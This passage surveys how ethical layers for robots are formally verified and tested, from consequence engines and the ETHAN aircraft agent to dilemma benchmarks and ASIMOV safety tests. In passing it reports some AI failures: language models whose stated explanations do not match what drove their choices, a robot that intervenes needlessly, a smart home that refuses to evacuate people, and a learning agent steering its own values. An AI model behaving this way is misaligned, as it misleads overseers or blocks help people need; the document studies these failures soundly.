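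A disadvantage of learned models is that nobody can work out what they will predict by reading them. When a HERA agent gets a consequence wrong, an engineer can find the faulty mechanism and correct that line. In a neural network, the error is spread over a vast number of parameters, and retraining may change other predictions too. A language model can explain its choice in words, but the experiments with corrupted predictions and ignored risk rankings show that the explanation may not describe what determined the choice.

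A robot that uses a world model is easier to inspect than one whose controller turns images directly into movements. Gaggar and colleagues point out that an engineer can use the model to predict what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, without running the robot. This is useful after an accident, provided that the model accurately predicts the effects of changed actions.

Designers can also limit the language model to drafting rules before planning starts. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), an expert describes the planning problem and names principles such as privacy. A language model drafts specific rules for that situation, the expert reviews and ranks them, and a conventional planner applies them. People can read every rule before the robot moves, but they still have to notice any that are missing. The planner can predict only the effects that the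 expert included in the problem description.

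## Proving what an ethical layer will do

People who read a robot's rules one at a time can miss what the rules do in combination. Model checking can reveal these effects, but its proofs cover only what the robot chooses given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

Such a proof doesn't show that the values are right either. If a designer ranked the robot's safety above people's, a model checker could prove that the robot always follows that ranking. Bremner and colleagues write that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but that one can show that it acts "for the right reasons". The second claim is slightly too strong, because the proof shows only that the robot acts for the reasons its designers wrote down.

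### A consequence engine built for checking

The original Bristol engine combined ethics and task in one weighted sum, inside a larger program. In 2015, Dennis and colleagues rewrote it as a separate component that a model checker could examine. The designer gives each outcome a severity number and ranks the types of actor, for example humans above robots. The engine then works as follows:

1. It simulates every available action and lists the outcomes for each type of actor.
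2. For the highest-ranked type, it adds up the severities under each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total.
3. It repeats this for the next type, using only the actions that remain.

If S(h, a) is the total severity for actor type *h* under action *a*, each round of filtering reduces a set of actions A to:

{a ∈ A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, a′) for every a′ ∈ A}

If several actions survive every round, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

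Suppose a person is walking towards a hole, and the severities are 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. The actions below are illustrative.

| Action | Severity for human | Severity for robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 10 | 0 | Removed in the human round |
| Collide with her | 4 | 4 | Removed in the human round |
| Scrape past a wall and block her path | 0 | 4 | Selected |
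| Block her path, then fall in | 0 | 10 | Removed in the robot round |

The two-branch rule of 2014 would have allowed the last two actions, because it did not use the robot's score once a human was in danger. The second round of filtering corrects this.

The filter ranks humans strictly above robots, but it adds up harms within each type. With these severities, bumping into three people scores 12 and letting one person fall scores 10, so the engine would let the person fall. A designer could prevent this by making the severity of a fall larger than any possible total for collisions. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the strict ranking of actors also has a drawback, because the robot could not move slightly too close to a person even to save itself from destruction.

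To check the engine on its own, they gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, a human collides, the robot falls, the robot collides. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. They used AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, to go through them all, and proved two properties of this kind:

- If the engine selects an action that lets a human fall, every other action would also let a human fall.
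- If it selects an action in which the robot falls, every other action would also make the robot fall, or would make a human fall or collide.

These results confirm that the engine follows the intended priorities. The test could not have revealed the problem with three collisions, because none of its actions involved more than one human collision.

### Two humans on a grid

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine in a simplified version of the rescue experiment. Their model needed a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

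The team proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because this is false in their model. In some situations the hole lies between the robot and a human, so the robot would fall in before reaching them. The team then proved a weaker property, that a human never falls in if the robot believes the human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them.

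This held for both humans because, whenever both were in danger, the hole blocked the robot's way to the second, so the property did not apply to that person. Otherwise, a robot that finds two people in danger at once should sometimes have to abandon one. The hole was in the way because the robot always moved first to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal. It did so because neither human appeared to be in danger at that point.

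Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a tool that calculates the probabilities of events. The first human never fell, but the second fell with probability 0.71875, even though the robot satisfied the property in every run. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it could not take into account that moving to the corner would rule out a later rescue.

The figures also differ greatly from those for physical robots. The robot on the grid always saved at least one human and saved both in about 28% of runs, while the e-puck rescuer did much worse on both counts. Dennis and colleagues attribute this mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot could reach any square in a single step. The humans on the grid also moved at random, whereas the e-pucks standing in for humans drove steadily towards the hole.

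### Checking a program that ran on a robot

Bremner and colleagues, three of whom had carried out the grid study, concluded from it that it is hard to extract an accurate model of an ethical module from ordinary robot code. They therefore wrote the decision module for their NAO robot with BDIPython, a library for writing BDI agents in Python. A second program translates the module into a form that AJPF can check. This works only if programmers keep the rules simple. For example, the part of a rule that carries out its effects may not contain loops or "if" statements.

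The checker treats the rest of the robot's software, including its simulator, as an outside source that may return any answer. Distances could take infinitely many values, so the checker uses only whether one task is better than, worse than or tied with another on each of Asimov's three laws. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible results for each pair of tasks.

Bremner and colleagues checked three properties of the task the robot chooses, compared with an alternative:

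- **First law:** if the chosen task puts the human in significant danger, the alternative puts the human in greater danger.
- **Second law:** if the chosen task leaves the robot farther from where a human ordered it to go, the alternative puts the human in more danger.
- **Third law:** if the chosen task puts the robot in more danger, the alternative is worse for human safety or for obedience.

With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. Adding a third task makes three pairs to compare, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations on the laws alone, and the team stopped that check after a week.

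Many of those combinations could never occur. The checker allowed cases in which task 1 kept the human safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No set of distances can produce such a cycle. In these cases the module selects nothing, so when the team tried to prove that the robot always eventually selects a task, the checker quickly found a counterexample.

They therefore added two assumptions. Comparisons had to be transitive, so if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. The overall ranking had to be antisymmetric, so no two tasks can each beat the other. With these restrictions, they proved all three properties for three tasks, and that the robot always selects a task. The model had about 1.7 million states, and the proofs of the three laws took between 64 and 76 hours each on a desktop computer.

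Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough for the proof because the layer's planner adds three. In their demonstrations, however, the module compared five tasks, the three added by the planner and the two original destinations. This difference probably doesn't matter, because the module selects a task only if it beats every other one, and each property concerns just two tasks. A short argument on paper therefore extends the result to any number of tasks.

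The model checker is still useful because it examines what the programmer wrote, not only what the designer intended. It would catch an accidentally reversed comparison between laws, which the argument on paper would not reveal. However, it checks a translation of the Python code, so it could miss an error in the translation. Bremner and colleagues recommend building a checker that examines the Python code directly.

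### Breaking a rule only when the alternatives are worse

ETHAN, an agent for uncrewed aircraft, may violate an ethical concern if its other options are worse. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assume that the aircraft's normal plans are ethical and comply with the rules of the air. ETHAN reasons about ethics only when it has no suitable plan or its plans have failed. An outside planner then proposes new plans and labels each with the concerns it might violate.

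The designers rank the concerns by seriousness. ETHAN compares the number of violations at the highest rank first, and moves down a rank only if two plans tie. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land:

| Landing place | Concerns at risk, with seriousness |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
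| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people is the only option with a concern at rank 5, so it is eliminated. The other two options tie at rank 4, but the power lines are worse than the road at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

The team ran the model checker on a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. ETHAN turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. ETHAN can then turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. The checker explored every way these plans could succeed or fail, including cases where the other aircraft appears or disappears at any point. The team proved that whenever ETHAN's chosen plan violates a concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. The model had only 54 states, and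 each proof took less than half a minute.

This property is weaker than a guarantee that the agent always chooses the best plan. In the low-fuel case, a faulty agent that landed among the power lines would also satisfy the property, since both alternatives violate a concern of rank 4 or 5. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can close this gap. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agent provably chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

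Those beliefs label a plan as possibly violating a concern, but they don't record how likely or severe the violation would be. ETHAN would therefore treat a tiny chance of hitting one person the same as a near-certainty of hitting twenty, and would damage any amount of property to avoid either.

### Correct reasoning, disastrous result

The JUNO agent, whose values change with context, has one overriding duty in the smart home. Dennis and colleagues wrote it as a formula:

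□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", B means the agent believes something and D means it attempts an action. The formula therefore means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. The checker tried every possible sequence of changes in context, and the property held for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent. The property does not guarantee that the agent will make the attempt by a particular time or that the attempt will succeed. If a user later changed the values so that the property no longer held, the checker could show a sequence of events that violates it, which would help the user fix the problem.

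The version of the home that followed double effect would have failed this check. It refused to evacuate people in the dark because having the lights on had a utility of −1 and was a means to their safety. A utilitarian agent would have evacuated them, since the total utility was 10 − 1 = 9. Dennis's *Verifiable Machine Ethics* presents a version of this example in which leaving the house also has a utility of −1. Leaving is a means to safety at any hour, so double effect would forbid evacuation even in daylight.

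The program applied double effect correctly, so it had no bug. Dennis and Fisher report that the developers could not agree on how to resolve the case, and use the case to distinguish two classes of property that a machine ethics system should have.

Proving properties in the first class shows that the program correctly implements its ethical theory, which often means that it always picks the least bad option by that theory's standard. The home that stayed dark would pass this test. Bremner and colleagues' module, which implements Asimov's laws, also passes, but Dennis and Fisher point out that passing does not show that those laws match anyone's values.

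Properties in the second class test whether the designers chose the right rules, by checking the system's behaviour in scenarios where the right behaviour is known. The home fails this kind of test. For the aircraft, Dennis and Fisher describe a check that kept the possible landing places fixed and varied which were available, to confirm that the aircraft would land on a road only if no empty field was available. Dennis's slides list overriding safety concerns and legal limits separately, as "sanity checking", while the 2024 paper groups JUNO's fire property with the scenarios.

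Software engineers make a similar distinction between verification, which asks whether they built the system correctly, and validation, which asks whether they built the correct system. Validation is harder to complete. Nearly everyone agrees that a smart home should evacuate people during a fire, but people disagree about trolley problems, so developers have no agreed answer to check the system against in those cases. They also have to think of the right scenarios to test, such as a fire after dark.

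### Checking rules that hold by degrees

The methods so far treat each belief as true or false. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. A patient's illness might be "severe" to degree 0.9, for example. In their case study, a care robot has to decide what to do when a competent adult refuses medicine. It estimates the risk of physical harm from the severity of the patient's condition and the patient's mental state:

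| Severity | Good mental state | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again immediately if it is high. The nine cells and three responses make twelve simple rules.

Dyoub and Lisi convert these rules into a Petri net, a diagram that links each rule's conditions to its conclusion. They then trace which conclusions the net can reach, looking for four kinds of structural error:

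- incompleteness, such as a condition that no other rule or input can supply
- inconsistency, where rules lead to contradictory conclusions
- circularity, where a chain of rules leads back to its start
- redundancy, where one rule repeats or is covered by another

They found none. These checks concern only the form of the rules. If someone swapped the responses so that the robot accepted refusals at high risk and insisted at low risk, the net would have the same structure and still pass.

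Dyoub and Lisi validated the rules by comparing them with a reference model based on experts' advice. The comparison showed that the robot had no information about the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, and no rule to try again later when the immediate risk was low but those consequences were not. They added both and ran two numerical tests. Each rule has a certainty between 0 and 1, and the truth value of its conclusion is that certainty multiplied by the lowest truth value among its required conditions.

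In the first test, the patient's condition was severe to degree 0.9 and their mental state bad to degree 0.8. The rule's certainty was 0.9, so high risk was true to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just above the required 0.7. In the second test, the experts expected the degree of truth for "try again later" to exceed 0.7, but Dyoub and Lisi calculated 0.64 and concluded that the model contained errors.

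That calculation leaves out the last rule's certainty of 0.8. Including it gives 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.51. No input could pass this test, because even if every condition were completely true, the two certainties on the path would limit the result to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The failure shows that the certainties are too low to reach the required score. It does not show that trying again later is bad advice. Finding the problem is still useful, because if a hospital set 0.7 as the minimum for acting, its robot would never try again later.

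The method makes experts' expectations explicit enough to test, but it depends on what the experts include. Neither the robot's rules nor the reference model has a separate factor for the patient's autonomy, although respecting it is half of the dilemma. At the time of the paper, Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the part of the system that calculates risk.

### From a finite model to the physical world

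Model checkers need a manageable number of states, which designers can achieve by simplifying the world or leaving it out. The grid simplified the world, so its probabilities apply only to a robot that can cross the arena in one step. Bremner and colleagues left the world out and let the checker supply any information. Their result therefore holds in any arena, but it does not show how often the robot will reach a person in time. Suppose a robot detects danger correctly in 95% of cases, and its interceptions succeed in 90% of those. Even with a perfect decision module, it will rescue people about 86% of the time.

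A proof about single decisions can also miss a failure that develops over several. The e-puck robot that hesitated between two proxy humans took the best-scoring action each time, and still often saved neither. Bremner and colleagues' three properties would not rule this out, because a robot could satisfy all of them on every cycle while switching back and forth. Ruling it out would require proving a separate property about keeping to one rescue, using a model of how the robot and the people move.

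The assumptions behind a proof can also fail. For example, a proof may assume that comparisons are never circular, but a programming error outside the decision module could make them so. Bremner and colleagues point to a method for turning such assumptions into a monitor that runs alongside the robot. If the monitor detects a violation, it can, for instance, warn that the proof no longer applies. It cannot detect a false belief that satisfies the assumptions, such as a position that is wrong by half a metre.

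Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut argue that the difficulty of scaling up formal methods, and their limited ability to use what a system learns from data, may restrict their use. When Bremner and colleagues added one task, checking time rose from under a minute to about three days, which supports the first point, though faster checkers and proofs that cover any number of tasks would help. On the second point, researchers have begun to apply proofs to systems that make predictions from data. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that Priya and Rao combined a logic of obligations and permissions with a logic of time to check properties such as fairness. They applied it to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend. *Formal Raising* proposes verifying an AI's ethics throughout its development, not only once the system is finished.

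## Testing the architectures

Researchers use physical robots, simulations, standard dilemmas, panels of ethicists and surveys of the public to find out whether a robot will notice a person in danger soon enough and whether people will accept what it does. Proofs do not answer these questions. Each method checks a different part of the system, so a design can do well on one and badly on another.

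### Robots and simulations

Trials with physical robots test the whole loop, from sensing to movement. They sometimes reveal unexpected faults, like the e-puck rescuer's hesitation between two proxy humans. But they are slow, so researchers usually run few of them. The NAO experiments with the single score apparently had five trials each. A robot that succeeds in all five trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure.

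Simulations can supply those numbers, as with the 2,000 traffic scenarios for the Munich planner, but they tend to make a design look better than it is. In the corridor experiment, the share of time that the robot with the consequence engine spent in danger was about seven times as large on the real floor as in simulation.

Some teams combine testing methods. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that makes a care robot follow a set of social, legal and ethical rules. Its developers interviewed experts about the rules, measured how well the software enforced them and how much time this added, and then built a proof of concept on a real robot. The system is rule-based, but a consequence-based one would also benefit from separate tests, because the rules, software and hardware can each fail separately. The interviews are the weakest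 part because the experts' backgrounds were in logic, formal verification and software engineering, so their approval is weak evidence of what patients and carers would want.

### What the surveys counted

In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues made what is still the fullest count of the field, classifying 49 papers on implemented or implementable ethical machines. One paper described two systems, so the count has 50 entries.

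| Type of ethics | Systems |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 15 |
| Hybrid | 12 |
| Consequentialist | 9 |
| Left to the user to configure | 4 |
| Case by case, without general principles | 2 |
| Unclear | 8 |

By their classification, 15 systems had been tested in some way, 9 had a formal proof and 1 had both. Another 14 had only an informal evaluation, such as a few worked examples, and 11 had none. Only two of the nine consequentialist systems had been tested, both of them Bristol robots. Two more had proofs, including the model-checked version of the Bristol engine.

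Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) compares ten implementations in more detail but does not count them by ethical theory. Three had user studies and five had simulations, including two that had both. The other four had neither.

The totals in the two surveys are a rough guide, and the surveys don't always agree about the same work. Tolmeijer and colleagues list the 2017 HERA paper as having no evaluation, while Nallur credits it with a user study and simulations. Nallur's comparison also has no column for proofs, so the ETHAN aircraft agent is among the four listed with neither a user study nor simulations.

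They also describe a field that has since changed. Only two of the 50 systems relied mainly on reinforcement learning, whereas a review by Vishwanath (2024) found 62 relevant papers on that technique alone. The most recent broad survey, by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, is a representative overview rather than a full count, but it describes much the same problem. There is no standard measure, many researchers invent their own criteria, and a considerable number of publications present no results.

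Zhong and colleagues also noticed that how researchers evaluate a system tends to depend on where its values come from. Researchers who start from an ethical theory usually use formal methods to check that the system obeys the theory. Those who start from people's judgements check whether the system reproduces them. This is sensible, but it means that most designs have only been tested against the standard they were built to meet.

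### The ethical Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Michael and Susan Anderson adapted the idea to test their GenEth program. An ethicist and the program each choose the better of two actions in the same set of dilemmas. The program passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's.

As *GENETH* reports, five ethicists answered 28 questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. This produced the 88% agreement mentioned earlier, but that figure needs some adjustment:

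- One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 89%, 89%, 86% and 75% of the questions, or about 85% overall.
- About 60% of the questions were cases from which the program had learned its principles, so it should have got those right.
- With two actions to choose from, guessing would match about half the answers.

On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program's answer. As one would expect, they disagreed most over whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment.

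The Andersons thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That would probably work, but it would make the test less like a robot's real task, which includes noticing those features without help.

A more basic objection is that a machine can agree with experts and still be wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that ethicists are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental questions, and that some researchers doubt whether ethicists have special expertise in moral judgement at all. Five ethicists could also agree because they all make the same mistake. The Andersons answer that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, so consensus is the right thing to test for. That works for a medication reminder, where the robot can hand the decision to a nurse, but less well for a robot beside a hole, because there may be no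 time to ask anyone and doing nothing is also a decision.

### Asking ordinary people

Surveys of the public can show whether people understand a robot's reasoning or would trust it, which was the aim of the studies of HERA's explanations and of the proposed care robot. They are less useful for establishing which action is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that popular moral opinion varies between cultures, and that large parts of the world accepted slavery until about a century and a half ago. The law can't settle the question either, since it doesn't cover most everyday conduct. For example, a robot that constantly lied to its owner would outrage people but might not break any law.

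Studies of this kind can also end up measuring something other than behaviour. PsyPost reported on one in which 286 American adults compared ten pairs of written answers explaining why an action was right or wrong. In each pair, a person wrote one answer and GPT-4, a language model now long out of date, wrote the other. The participants rated the model's answers more highly. This is evidence that GPT-4 could write convincing moral explanations, but a robot that could do the same might still fail to help someone in danger.

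### Why dilemmas are popular

In Nallur's 2020 survey, simulated dilemmas were the most common way to evaluate an ethical machine. Besides the trolley problem, researchers often used three others:

- **The Burning Room.** A robot could rescue an object from a fire at the risk of its own destruction, but doesn't know whether its owner values the object more than the robot.
- **Cake or Death.** An agent has to choose between baking a cake and killing someone. A badly designed agent that is still learning its values may steer what it learns so as to avoid the harder choice.
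- **The Lying Dilemma.** A care robot could deceive a patient into taking exercise.

Dilemmas appeal largely for practical reasons. Testing a physical robot's ethics takes expensive, careful experiments, whereas a programmer can write a dilemma in a few lines and try it on almost any design. Engineers also want a benchmark, and Nallur expects them to keep using dilemmas until someone offers an alternative. Dilemmas do have the real strength of distinguishing between theories. The lever and footbridge cases immediately showed that HERA's version of double effect differs from its version of utilitarianism.

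A trolley problem is a limited test of how a robot will behave on an ordinary day, because it lists the options, makes the outcomes certain and removes every irrelevant detail. This leaves most of the robot's decision loop untested. Tests of language models have the same limitation. According to *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on evaluating such models' ethics and found that the vast majority used prepackaged scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. A model can do well on these without being able to pick out a moral problem from ordinary information.

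A set of dilemmas also leaves out the uneventful situations in which a household robot will spend nearly all its time. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a robot intervenes in every dangerous one but also in 1% of the harmless ones. It would get a perfect score on any test made up only of dangerous cases. In the home, it would intervene needlessly about ten times for every time it was needed, and its owner would probably switch it off.

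Tolmeijer and colleagues are fairly hopeful about testing because dilemmas are rare. In many everyday settings, unlike in trolley problems, experts and the public largely agree on what decent behaviour is, so tests can have right answers. They want specialists in each field to collect typical cases and the answers they agree on. That seems a better use of effort than more trolley problems. In 2023 the available benchmarks were still "small ad hoc collections of examples", according to Louise Dennis in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, a paper she wrote with Nallur and colleagues.

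### Who supplies the options and the evidence

Dennis and Fisher compared the main designs in 2018 by asking what each needs to work. Their findings show that the early tests had left out much of the problem.

| Design | Where candidate actions come from | Where information about outcomes comes from | Later or additional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | The weapon's controller | Facts supplied with the scenario | Conversations between patients and carers |
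| GenEth | Scenarios written by hand | Scores for each ethical feature | Simulated NAO robots with six possible actions |
| Consequence engines | A grid of destinations, later a short list | Simulation | From e-pucks to NAOs |
| ETHAN | An outside planner | Labels attached to each plan | None reported in the comparison |

The third column matters most. Every design except the consequence engines relied on something else to turn the situation into statements or scores that the ethical reasoner could use. In the case studies, either a very simple mechanism did this or the experimenters provided the answer themselves, acting as an "oracle". The tests therefore checked whether the machine chose well when given the right description, not whether it could produce that description. Consequence engines produce their own descriptions, but only of physical dangers that their designers put into the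 simulator.

The last column is more encouraging, although mostly just the general arrangement carried over. Parkinson's disease can weaken the facial muscles, so carers may misread a patient's feelings and the relationship can suffer. The Georgia Tech team built a system to watch for trouble in such conversations, reusing the governor's division between gathering evidence and judging it. But the evidence was now things like raised voices, the judging part used a different kind of rule, and the system intervened between people instead of vetoing a machine's proposals. The NAO robots needed a new GenEth principle, which divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions. The Bristol group rewrote the list of options and the scoring formula when it changed robots. A designer who moves one of these systems to a new job should expect to keep the software's overall design but redo the values and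 the evidence.

Dennis and Fisher proposed building for this from the start. An arbiter module would make the ethical decision, and separate modules would each assess one concern, such as safety or privacy, by whatever method suits it. An engineer could then replace the privacy module without changing the arbiter. Dennis and Fisher had not yet built the system, and they said the design solved none of the problems they had listed.

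### Safety benchmarks for robots that use learned models

Recent benchmarks focus on the step that older tests skipped. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series tests the vision and language models that now control some robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduces the first version. Semantic safety covers dangers that a robot can recognise only by understanding what it sees or hears, as opposed to obstacles it might bump into.

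*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, introduces the second version, which covers common-sense knowledge about physical harm, for instance that a box may be too heavy to lift and that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is for robots in which one model reasons about the task and another controls the movements. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help. An ethical governor also refuses commands, so ASIMOV-Agentic is the closest of the three to a test of an ethical layer.

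Google's published claims about its models are mostly comparative. In April 2026, Google called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 its safest robotics model to date, and said it was better at complying with safety policies on spatial tasks designed to make it fail. It has since said the same of the next version, ER 2, which is better at noticing when someone is close and waiting until the area is clear. These rankings are useful to Google's engineers, but a hospital would need to know how often the best model still fails, and in which situations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the feature that makes robots stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

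These benchmarks also test a model's knowledge more than the robot's architecture. Two robots that used the same model would do equally well on the question about hot coffee, even if one weighed consequences and the other followed fixed rules. And a model that identifies a danger may still act for other reasons, as the experiments with the girl and the submerged camera showed.

### Running different designs on the same task

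No published study appears to have tested a consequence engine, a causal-model reasoner and a constrained planner on the same task. The two NAO designs came close, with nearly the same arena and the same three laws, but the robots moved at different speeds and used different thresholds for danger. Zhong and colleagues describe a study by Stenseke and Balkenius that ran three ethical algorithms in ten simulated situations. It mainly measured how long they took, and compared them qualitatively in other respects. Researchers can also use Ethical Smart Grid, a free shared test environment, but it models an energy network and is a poor substitute for testing robots in a room with people.

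Nallur and colleagues conclude that nobody can say scientifically which mechanism is best, because there are so few common problems and accepted solutions. Even repeating old experiments can be difficult. Nallur's earlier survey linked to code for only four of its ten implementations.

A fair comparison could first give every design the same candidate actions and forecasts, so that only the decision rule differed. Dennis and Fisher's separate arbiter would make this easy to arrange. In a second round, the systems would have the same sensors, but each would find its own options and make its own predictions. Without the first round, testers couldn't tell whether a design did better because of its decision rule or its forecasting.

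The designs would also need to encode the same values. The people affected could write down in ordinary language what they want from the robot, and each team could have the same amount of time to encode it. The study in which seven experts programmed a car in two ways shows that this is practical. Somebody other than the designers should write the scenarios and keep some of them secret until the designs are final. Most scenarios should be uneventful, and some should include faulty sensors.

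Testers should report injuries, needless interventions, delays to the task and computing time separately. Combining them into one score would require choosing weights, and a robot that happened to use the same weights would have an unfair advantage. Testers would also need to run many more trials than usual. By the standard formula, distinguishing a robot that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time takes roughly 430 trials of each. Most of these would have to be simulations, with enough physical trials to check that the results hold for real robots.

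The scenario of the robot at the hole would make a reasonable first test, since it is easy to set up and most of these designs could represent it. Testers would have to record whether each robot followed its own principle as well as count falls, because a robot that follows the do-no-harm principle would let the walker fall even if its program worked correctly.
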